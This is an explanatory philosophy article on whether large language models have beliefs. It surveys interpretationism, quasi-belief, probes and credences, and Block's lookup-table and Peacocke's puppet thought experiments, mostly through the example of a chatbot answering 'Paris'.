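# Being interpreted as having a belief and actually having one: what it would take for a language model to believe

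## Attributing a belief and having one

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what the capital of France is, the chatbot answers "Paris", and the user tells a friend that the chatbot believes this. The user has attributed a belief to the chatbot, which means saying, from the outside, that it has one. People routinely explain each other's behaviour this way, and they now do the same with chatbots and the large language models that generate the chatbots' text. But attributing a belief to something doesn't give it the belief. Whether a language model has any beliefs, and what having one would involve, are questions for the philosophy of mind, and philosophers who agree on how the software works still disagree about the answers.

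The user's remark raises three questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the attribution predicts well. Someone who thinks the chatbot believes that Paris is the capital will expect it to name Paris again tomorrow, to send a tourist who wants to see the French parliament to Paris, and to correct a pupil who writes "Marseille". If those expectations are mostly right, the attribution is useful for predicting what the chatbot will say.

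Whether a belief attribution is true is a separate question from whether it helps predict behavior. People say that the sun goes down and successfully plan their evenings by it, though it is the Earth that turns. A true attribution can also predict almost nothing that a person will do. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an American who never leaves home and believes that there is at least one church in Nice.

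Two people can agree that the chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France but disagree about what makes that attribution true. For one, it is how the chatbot answers across thousands of conversations, and for the other, it is something inside the network. They could therefore disagree about whether a second system has the belief if it gives the same answers but works differently inside.

Attributing a belief to a language model may help predict its behavior even if the model doesn't have that belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) evaluates belief attributions purely as predictions, and concedes that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that the models believe anything. Some philosophers take a similar view of belief in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes instrumentalists as holding that talk of belief is useful whether or not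 beliefs are fully real. Milder instrumentalists compare beliefs to the equator. It is true that some countries lie on the equator, even though there is no stripe on the ground.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) separate three questions about degrees of confidence: whether scientists mean it literally when they attribute them to models, whether models have them, and whether the usual experiments measure them accurately. They point out that a model could have degrees of confidence that the experiments measure incorrectly.

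Whether a language model has beliefs affects how we can explain its behaviour, whether it can deceive, and perhaps whether it has moral status. People explain what agents do mainly by their beliefs and desires, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether such explanations are true of language models or at best metaphorical. A chatbot that gives a false answer has lied only if it believes the answer is false; otherwise it has made a mistake. For this reason, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can separate strategic deception from simpler behaviour without making claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Moral status may also depend on belief, since on one leading theory a life goes well when its owner's desires are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*,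 note that many philosophers define desire and belief in terms of each other, so a system with both might be something people can harm.

### Belief, credence and other attitudes

In philosophy, "belief" has a broader meaning than in ordinary English. It covers roughly every case of taking something to be true, and it doesn't imply a creed, doubt or reflection. In this sense, people believe that they have heads. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) list the existence of God alongside 2 + 2 = 4 and Trenton being the capital of New Jersey. Saying that the chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France therefore doesn't imply that it feels strongly about it.

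The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris est la capitale de la France" are two sentences that express the same proposition, so a chatbot that gives the answer in both languages would be expressing one belief, if it has any. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. It is usually written "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. For example, a schoolchild believes that Paris is the capital of France, a citizen of Lyon regrets that it is, and a government might intend that it stop being the capital.

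A system's attitude toward a proposition matters, as well as the proposition itself. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal. Supposing is another attitude that an observer could mistake for belief. People suppose that it is raining to work out what would follow, without believing that it is. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "Lyon is the capital of France" in a piece of alternative history has not given good evidence that it believes this.

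Belief also seems to come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One standard way to determine a person's credence is through bets. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for the ticket.

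The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known difficulty with defining belief as credence above some cut-off. Someone who holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the question as open, yet flatly believe, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. If both states are reasonable, no single cut-off will separate what she believes from what she doesn't.

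The last distinction is between stored and occurrent beliefs. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and this is a stored belief. It becomes occurrent, meaning active at that moment, when a quiz question brings it to mind. Philosophers more often say "dispositional" than "stored", but that word is easily confused with dispositionalism, a theory of what belief is in general.

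### How a language model produces "Paris"

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple computing units. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists through many layers. At each layer, it adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, so the list for "is" comes to depend on "capital" and "France". The network uses the final list for the last token to compute the probability of each possible next token. The software picks a likely one, say "Paris", adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps.

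The network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights set the strengths of the connections between units. Training fixes them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are temporary values that the network computes while it processes a text, and they change with the text.

The context window is the stretch of text that a model can process at once. It holds the user's question, the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer. Text outside the window does not affect the next token unless something puts it back, so some developers wrap the model in a larger program that does this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe "language agents" of this kind, which keep files of observations and plans in plain English and feed the relevant entries back to the model.

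Chalmers proposes that a network would encode stored attitudes in its weights and occurrent attitudes in its activations. This works well for information about Paris, which appeared repeatedly in the training data. It works less well for something the user typed a minute ago, such as "I moved to Lyon last week". That information is in the context window, and no weight has changed to record it. A language agent may also keep it in a file.

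Training usually has two stages, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call pretraining and posttraining. In pretraining, the model processes a body of text that often contains trillions of words. It repeatedly assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Sentences saying that Paris is the capital of France are common, and each one adjusts the weights to make "Paris" a slightly more probable continuation.

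The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but can't be relied on to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", as a quiz sheet would. In posttraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example requests with suitable responses, and then on human rankings of its responses, so that it becomes more likely to give helpful, honest and harmless ones.

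Goldstein and Levinstein give the obvious reason to doubt that a language model has beliefs, which is that pretraining rewards plausible continuations and nothing in it directly rewards truth. Millière and Buckner warn against drawing too much from that. They call the inference from "the model learned by predicting tokens" to "predicting tokens is all it does" the "redescription fallacy". The inference fails because the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system ended up doing.

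The probabilities that a language model constantly computes are probabilities of tokens, so they can't be read directly as credences, even though both run from 0 to 1. Suppose that a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is". Most of the remaining 0.2 might go to tokens such as "a" or "located", which could begin "a beautiful city" or "located on the Seine", and neither continuation counts against Paris being the capital. Inferring a credence in a proposition from the probability of a piece of text takes a further argument, and Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street regard this "bridging problem" as intractable.

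Researchers who want to look past the output often use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some property off a model's activations. To build one for truth, they collect sentences that they know to be true or false ("Paris is the capital of France", "Lyon is the capital of France"), run each through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then train the probe to sort the recordings into true and false. The simplest kind computes a score

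*s* = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of the same length that sets how much each activation counts, and *b* is a constant. A score above zero means "true", and one below zero means "false". Training the probe consists of finding the *w* and *b* that sort the recordings best, while the model's own weights stay as they were. The researchers then try the probe on sentences that they left out of its training.

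If the probe does well on these, the activations contain information that separates the true sentences from the false ones, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes to match.

### What each theory would check

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief if and only if the best rational interpretation of its behaviour assigns it that belief. Its best-known defenders, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, do not require the system to have any particular internal machinery. In the Paris case, an interpretationist would check whether the chatbot's answers, taken together, make more sense if it believes Paris is the capital than under a rival assumption, such as that it aims to repeat whatever the user seems to think.

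The view allows for mistaken attributions, since one user's offhand remark may be far from the best interpretation. It also varies in strength, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use two distinctions from the philosopher William Child to separate the versions. On a constitutive version, having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, while on a non-constitutive version the two merely always go together. On a pure version, being interpretable is enough for belief, while a supplemented version adds background conditions, which might exclude thermometers. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief", from *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, lets people discuss interpretable behaviour without taking a side. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing a belief, whether or not it really believes.

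According to dispositionalism, to have a belief is to be disposed to act, infer and perhaps feel in the ways typical of someone who has it. The dispositions make up the belief, much as a readiness to seek out company and talk to strangers makes up extraversion. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel lists what to look for in a language model, with Paris as one of his examples. The model should consistently answer "Paris" when asked and mention it when relevant. It should rarely deny that answer or plead ignorance, and it should draw the obvious consequences and stay consistent unless it gets new evidence. Much of this concerns how the model would respond to prompts that nobody has typed. Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief also requires conscious experience, so he writes "belief*" for the behavioural and cognitive part alone.

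Representationalism is the view that having a belief requires an inner state that stands for the proposition and plays the causal role of belief. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A representationalist would look inside the network for a state that stands for Paris being the capital of France, and check whether that state drives the answers. Thousands of correct answers would be evidence of such a state. But if nothing inside the chatbot stood for the proposition, a representationalist would deny that it believed Paris was the capital, even if it answered perfectly. A pure interpretationist could still say that it did believe this.

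## How beliefs are assigned from behaviour

A man looks out of his window, takes an umbrella and leaves for work. His neighbour concludes that he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. She is probably right, although she can't see his beliefs or desires. Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of this kind assigns to it, so they need to explain how the neighbour infers the man's belief from his behaviour.

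The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the neighbour's method the intentional stance. *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita, 2026) quotes his procedure in full. The neighbour first decides to treat the man as a rational agent. She then works out what he ought to believe, given his situation. The sky is grey and the radio has forecast rain, so he ought to believe that rain is likely. She works out what he ought to want in the same way. He is in office clothes, which people usually want to keep dry. Finally, she predicts that he will do whatever would get him what he wants if his beliefs were true.

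Dennett contrasted this with two other ways to predict behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the object will do what its maker built it to do, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven.

The neighbour has to work out the man's beliefs and desires together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined each in terms of the other in 1984, in a passage quoted by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini and also by Goldstein and Levinstein. On his definition, someone wants P if he is apt to do what would bring P about, supposing his beliefs were true. He believes P if he is apt to do what would satisfy his desires, supposing that P and the rest of his beliefs were true. A single action therefore can't tell the neighbour what the man believes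 and wants, because many combinations of belief and desire would explain it.

### What the umbrella leaves open

Someone could instead explain the umbrella by saying that the man wants to get wet and believes the day will be dry unless he carries one, because carrying an umbrella brings on rain. Given that desire and those beliefs, he should take the umbrella. Without the belief that carrying it brings on rain, wanting to get wet would give him no reason to take it. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. He concludes that an interpreter needs some standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances.

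An interpreter who follows the principle of charity prefers interpretations on which a person is mostly right and mostly consistent. If a man has seen people carry umbrellas on hundreds of dry days, the principle counts heavily against interpreting him as believing that umbrellas cause rain.

The man's later behaviour also counts against the odd interpretation. When a shower starts, he opens the umbrella, though a man who wanted to get wet would keep it closed. A defender could add that the man thinks umbrellas let water through, but would need another explanation if he forgot the umbrella and sheltered in a doorway. The ordinary interpretation explains both actions without additions.

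Some of the alternatives are harder to exclude. Let *p* be the man's credence that it will rain, *w* how much he minds getting soaked, and *c* the nuisance of carrying an umbrella all day. If the umbrella keeps him completely dry, he should take it when

*p* × *w* > *c*

Suppose the nuisance of carrying an umbrella is *c* = 2. A man with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain, who minds a soaking a lot (*w* = 10), should take the umbrella, since 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2. So should a man with a credence of 0.6 who minds half as much (*w* = 5), since 0.6 × 5 is also 3. Both men take the umbrella, although one doubts that it will rain and the other expects it to.

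Bets look like a way to separate them. If a ticket pays $1 in the event of rain, the doubter should pay up to 30 cents for it and the other man up to 60. But suppose that money is worth 3.5 times as much to the doubter on a wet day, when he needs a taxi. He pays for the ticket whatever the weather, so the most he should pay is

(0.3 × 3.5) / (0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.05 / 1.75 = 0.60

He will pay 60 cents as well. Wilder cites the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem that anyone with sufficiently coherent preferences acts as if maximising expected value according to some set of probabilities. But the theorem yields a unique set of probabilities only if a prize is worth the same in every state of the world, and the taxi case violates that condition.

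A person may also act as if something were true without believing it. If the man is carrying a borrowed violin, he may plan as though rain were certain while thinking it unlikely. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in calling this acceptance. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. To tell them apart, an interpreter could take away the violin, leave the forecast as it was, and see whether the man still plans as though rain were certain. Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary the stakes and the evidence for language models in the same way.

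An interpretation must also hold together over time. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* turns this into mathematics, using a standard model of an agent that acts while seeing only part of its situation. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), an interpretation assigns a set of probabilities to each physical state of a system. Those probabilities have to change as Bayes' theorem requires, and the system's actions have to be the best ones available given its probabilities and its goal. Suppose the man knows that grey clouds come before 90% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. If the neighbour gives him a credence of 0.3 before he opens the curtains, then once he has seen grey clouds she must give him

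(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.56

She can't choose the second number freely to fit whatever he does next.

### When the interpreter doesn't know the language

The neighbour could ask the man what he thinks, but then she would have to understand his answer. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the speaker thinks. He called this task radical interpretation.

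Suppose the man is Finnish, the neighbour knows no Finnish, and he tends to say "Sataa" when it is raining. If she knew what he believed at those moments, she could work out what the word means, and vice versa, but she knows neither. The word might mean "It's raining", in which case he is usually right, or "It's dry", in which case he is nearly always wrong. Under the principle of charity, she assumes that he is mostly right about things in plain view, so she takes the word to mean "It's raining". She can still attribute an occasional mistake to him, for instance if he says "Sataa" when a garden sprinkler hits the window.

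The principle of charity gives bad results if it means interpreting people as being right as often as possible. If a man hears a forecast of rain and the day turns out dry, an interpreter maximising his true beliefs would say that he had expected a dry day. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity instead, which is to attribute to people the attitudes we would have had in their circumstances. On that principle, the man falsely believed that it would rain, because he had heard the forecast. Someone interpreting a language model could similarly allow for its training text and expect it to share mistakes that are common there.

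Language models mostly use words that already have meanings, but radical interpretation can still be needed when they make up a name. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give an example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plainly Robespierre, though probably no one had called him Marion Starlight before.

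An interpreter can explain the text by supposing that the model intends the name "Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. The interpreter can then predict the model's answers to questions nobody has asked yet, such as that Starlight was born in Arras. Lederman and Mahowald admit that many other explanations are possible and that researchers still need to find out how reliably models do this.

### Whether the pattern is real

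Philosophers can make two different claims about interpretation. On the evidential claim, the fact that we can interpret a system as having a belief is a sign that it has one, just as an exit poll that puts a candidate ahead is evidence that she has won. On the constitutive claim, being interpretable in that way is what believing is, just as having the most votes is what winning is. A representationalist can accept the evidential claim and agree that a man's carrying an umbrella is excellent evidence that he believes it will rain, while thinking that the belief itself is a state in his head. If the behaviour of a puppet, or of a machine that looks up all its answers in an enormous table, were interpretable enough, the constitutive claim would imply that it has beliefs, while the evidential claim would leave open that it has none.

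Davidson and Dennett went beyond the claim that behaviour is evidence of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Davidson's view that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn", and Dennett's view that any system the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Researchers can use the stance without accepting either view. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, infers an agent's goal from the first half of its run to predict the second half, but makes no claim about mental states.

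Dennett used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life in a 1991 paper, "Real Patterns", to explain why good predictions should make a belief real. The game is played on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. The glider is an arrangement of five "on" cells that reappears in the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

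Suppose someone wants to know what a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with a single glider on it will look like after 400 steps. Applying the rules to every cell takes 400 million calculations. Someone who has noticed the glider can divide 400 by 4 and move it 100 cells along the diagonal, provided nothing is in the way. The rules don't mention gliders, but Dennett thought a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is more compact than a list of every cell, even if the description gets a few cells wrong. He thought beliefs are real in this sense. An interpreter who knows that the man expects rain can predict what he will do with the umbrella, which she could never do by tracking his neurons.

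In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) apply the argument to the characters that users meet in conversation with language models. Someone who attributes beliefs and desires to the character can easily predict a good deal of the conversation, whereas nobody could predict it by working through every computation in the network and every event in the user's brain. They conclude that the character and its mind exist as real patterns, much as gliders do, but they don't claim that the character is conscious.

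### ChatGPT and quasi-belief

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Under their definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes this definition and tests predictions of this kind numerically.

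A chatbot's actions are mostly pieces of text. One hypothesis is that ChatGPT believes that Paris is the capital of France and wants to give people correct information. This predicts that it will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital, and that it will correct a pupil who writes "Marseille". A rival hypothesis, like the one about the man who wants to get wet, is that ChatGPT believes the capital is Lyon and wants to mislead people. It would then avoid saying "Lyon" and might well say "Paris". But a chatbot that wants to mislead people should also give wrong answers about the boiling point of water. When it doesn't, the interpreter has to add that it only wants to mislead people about France, and the hypothesis gets more complicated with every topic she tries.

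The definition doesn't guarantee that every language model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model's behaviour could be too disorganised for it to have beliefs and desires, even if its network represents the world. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman think that this kind of interpretation fails for a model as a whole. The same model explains geography to one user and writes speeches for a flat-earther in another user's play, and no simple set of beliefs predicts both. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein instead treats each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires.

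Lederman and Mahowald argue that even someone who doubts interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs, provided she gives the theory some credence and agrees that it supports attributing beliefs to them. Suppose she gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3, and thinks the probability that language models have beliefs is 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. Her overall credence that they have beliefs should be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, compared with 0.1 if she ruled the theory out.

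Chalmers thinks that language models plausibly have beliefs if interpretationism is correct, but that most philosophers reject it because they don't think interpretable behaviour is enough for belief. He avoids having to decide whether it is correct by using the interpretationist's conditions to define a new term, "quasi-belief", an approach he calls "quasi-interpretivism". Because he is stipulating what a word means, his definition can't be false in the way that a theory of belief can. A system can have both quasi-beliefs and beliefs, so it would be a misuse of the term to say that language models have quasi-beliefs *instead of* beliefs.

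A quasi-belief can still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be most helpful and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, it will give that solution, other things being equal. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them too.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, so the term doesn't capture what seems different about modern systems. He adds that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and that what remains is closer to a prediction from context than to a psychological state. In response to worries about instability, Chalmers says that interpretation needs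 only a core of consistent behaviour, and that a model may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where its behaviour is erratic. The villain example may also be less of a problem than Congdon suggests, because a model playing a liar has to avoid the right answer reliably, and an interpreter could take that as a sign that it has the ordinary belief and a different desire.

### Thermostats and chess programs

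If being interpretable is enough for belief, many things may have beliefs. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room cools to 18, and someone could predict this by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. DeVita objects that, from the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat. He thinks such descriptions can be coherent and predict well but still be false, because Deep Blue might just be processing data about positions. In his view, words like "believe" and "know" imply the sort of psychology that living things have, and people who apply them to language models make the same mistake.

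Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's view that a system we can interpret as having beliefs actually has them only when attributing beliefs explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. An older thermostat, for example, contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch. This physical explanation is about as simple as one that attributes beliefs to the thermostat, and it also covers what happens when the strip rusts.

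Lederman and Mahowald take "better" to mean that the attribution gives a sufficiently simpler explanation and makes accurate predictions about a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is no simpler than appealing to gravity, and it wrongly suggests that an apple on a table will try to roll off. But if we explained a woman's purchase of a cup of coffee in terms of her cells, the explanation would be vastly more complicated than saying she wants coffee, and hardly more accurate.

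This reply works for the thermostat but not for Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. No spectator could follow those calculations, but anyone who assumed it knew the rules and wanted to win could predict that it would recapture if its queen was taken. Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs to both machines. He saw no sharp line even between a thermostat and a person, though he thought a thermostat's beliefs would have very little content. If an engineer connected the same device to a water tank, its "belief" would be about the tank, without any other change to the device. Lederman and Mahowald also accept that very simple creatures could have beliefs, but stress that this doesn't make them conscious, sentient or intelligent.

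Davidson was much stricter. He thought that having a belief requires understanding that one could be wrong, and that only creatures that communicate in language understand this. This excludes thermostats and Deep Blue, but also dogs, which many people find hard to accept. The implication for chatbots is less clear, because they use language and correct their mistakes when users point them out.

Keeling and Street face a similar problem with fiction. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man talks to a volleyball called Wilson, and viewers can easily say what Wilson thinks. But the man has to invent everything Wilson does. A language model generates its character's side of the conversation itself, in a way that fits the user's picture of the character. Keeling and Street think this is critical to whether a character has a mind.

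DeVita's objection depends on whether attributing a belief implies anything about brains. Interpretationists deny that it does, and they can point out that people attributed beliefs to each other for thousands of years before anyone knew what neurons did. DeVita also calls quasi-belief explanations hollow, because they borrow psychological words and might miss states peculiar to AI systems. He proposes instead a "B-state", in which a system receives a query, consults its stored information and returns an answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. But he still requires that the system be interpretable as working in this way. A B-state also has no connection with any goal, so on its own it could record the umbrella man's credence in rain but couldn't explain why he takes the umbrella.

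### Whether belief needs an interpreter

Interpretationists say that a person's behaviour only has to be interpretable for him to have beliefs. On their view, the man with the umbrella would still have beliefs if he lived alone on an island with nobody to interpret him, just as salt in a sealed jar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. This is their reply to the objection that they make a person's beliefs depend on somebody else.

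Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates. Whether plates exist depends on whether geology's best theory includes them, and that depends on whether they help explain what geologists observe. Nobody infers from this that plates came into existence when geologists thought of them, or that they are merely "as if" objects. Goldstein thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, whether or not the system contains structured representations. He and Lederman call their view "objective interpretationism".

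The standards for a good interpretation may still depend on who is interpreting. Attributing a belief to the man is useful to the neighbour partly because she can't calculate what his neurons will do. Dennett imagined Martians who can make such calculations. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone without thinking about beliefs. Dennett argued that they would still miss something real, because the broker could have placed the same order with different movements, or by email, and had the same effect on the market. This is a good reason to think that the pattern is there whoever is looking. But "sufficiently well" still leaves open how much inaccuracy an interpreter should accept for the sake of a simpler description.

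Two interpretations may also be equally good. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each dismissing as noise some of what the other predicts, and that there might be no further fact about who was right. Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius, where different numbers describe the same facts. The umbrella man's bets fit a credence of 0.3 in rain, with money worth 3.5 times as much if it rains, just as well as they fit a credence of 0.6, with money worth the same in all weathers. One can convert either description into the other without changing the bets it predicts. But doubting that it will rain and expecting it to rain seem to be different states of mind, whereas 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. A representationalist can say that something in the man's head settles which state he is in.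 An interpretationist has to say that no fact settles it if nothing he would ever do or say could distinguish the two.

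## Cases where a system seems to believe but may not

Interpretationists think that a system with the right behaviour has beliefs, whatever goes on inside it. Their critics describe hypothetical systems that would behave just like a believer and yet, to most people, seem to believe nothing. These systems don't have to be realistic, because interpretationism is a claim about what belief is, and one possible counterexample would refute it. For language models, it also matters whether they resemble the hypothetical systems.

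### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines a huge team that records on tape every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the user replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the answers in character, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

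If someone asks this machine for the capital of France, and then where to see the French parliament, it answers both sensibly. An interpreter would say that it believes Paris is the capital. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", meaning by intelligence the possession of thought or reason. He argues that because the machine can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types but has no intelligence, being able to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence. One can argue the same way about belief. According to Block, the machine lacks the right kind of inner processing.

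Block allows that a mind could work quite differently from ours, as a Martian's might, and still be intelligent. He claims only that some kinds of inner processing rule out intelligence, however sensible the behaviour. One, he thinks, is mimicking a person by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. Another is looking up what somebody else has thought. If the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

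Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Cameron (2013) explains in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* that Ben-Yami compares the machine to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who stands under Roxane's balcony and repeats the poetry that Cyrano whispers to him. The machine also gets its lines from others, and would have talked nonsense if the programmers had entered nonsense. But a child would also repeat her teachers' mistake if they had told her that Lyon was the capital of France, and she would still have beliefs.

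McDermott (2013) gives a better reply in *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind so well that people are willing to credit it with beliefs. Programmers often speed up a program by working out results in advance and storing them. An automatic procedure could repeat this until the program consisted only of stored results. It would then be Block's table, except that no team of people would have thought up the answers. McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should also attribute them to the optimised version. A defender of Block can answer that the program did its thinking while it was working out the results, and that the table only records them. This is plausible, but it means that whether the machine thinks depends on where its table came from as well as how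 the machine uses it.

Nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible. That is fair if he is targeting a theory of what belief is, but language models are real machines and have to store whatever they use.

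Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 100 tokens, each about as long as a short paragraph, is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

A very large model has about 10^12 parameters. If each parameter could store the right continuation of one string, the model would cover one string in 10^458. Nearly all of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^400 made sense, 10^70 would remain, far too many to store. Almost none of them could have appeared in training either, because a text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 different strings of that length.

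A language model therefore can't be a lookup table. It has to compute most of its answers from something far more compact than a list of them, though it may sometimes reproduce a memorised passage. Block's objection that the intelligence belongs to the programmers doesn't apply either, because no engineer thought of the answers beforehand.

The arithmetic doesn't show that a model has beliefs. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers, about 10^16 possible sums, without a stored table, because its circuits carry digits from one column to the next. Few people think it believes anything. Block also mentions a machine that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and such a machine could be small enough to build. To find out whether a language model is a very sophisticated version of that kind of machine, researchers have to look at how it computes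 its answers.

### The puppet

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, which he called The Body. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars. Martians have given the computer a vast number of instructions about what a typical human with a particular history would do in response to particular stimulation. The Body therefore behaves just as a person would. If it took an umbrella to work, its neighbours would say it expected rain. Peacocke thinks it is "just a Martian marionette", with no beliefs or desires.

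In *Interpretivism*, Byrne thinks that shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it in The Body's skull ought to make no difference to what we say about The Body's mental life. If so, neither the distance nor the Martians matter, though the word "marionette" suggests that the trouble is the source of control. Peacocke mentions neither in his own diagnosis, which Cameron quotes. He objects that The Body and the computer contain no states related to one another in the way that beliefs, memories and intentions are. If he is right, The Body lacks beliefs for much the same reason as the lookup table does.

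If the Martians instead listened to every question and chose every movement, someone would expect rain, but it would be a Martian and not The Body. Byrne points out that this version would be more damaging to interpretationism, because an interpreter would have to know whether the controllers were thinkers before she could decide about The Body. The Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, so she might never reach a verdict.

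If Byrne is right, it is irrelevant that a chatbot may run in a data centre a thousand miles from the user's phone. Developers influence its answers through training and through instructions in the context window, but they don't read each question and choose the reply. In this respect a language model is unlike a puppet with a live operator or a two-way radio. Block draws a similar contrast between his machine and a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because a person at the other end hears the questions.

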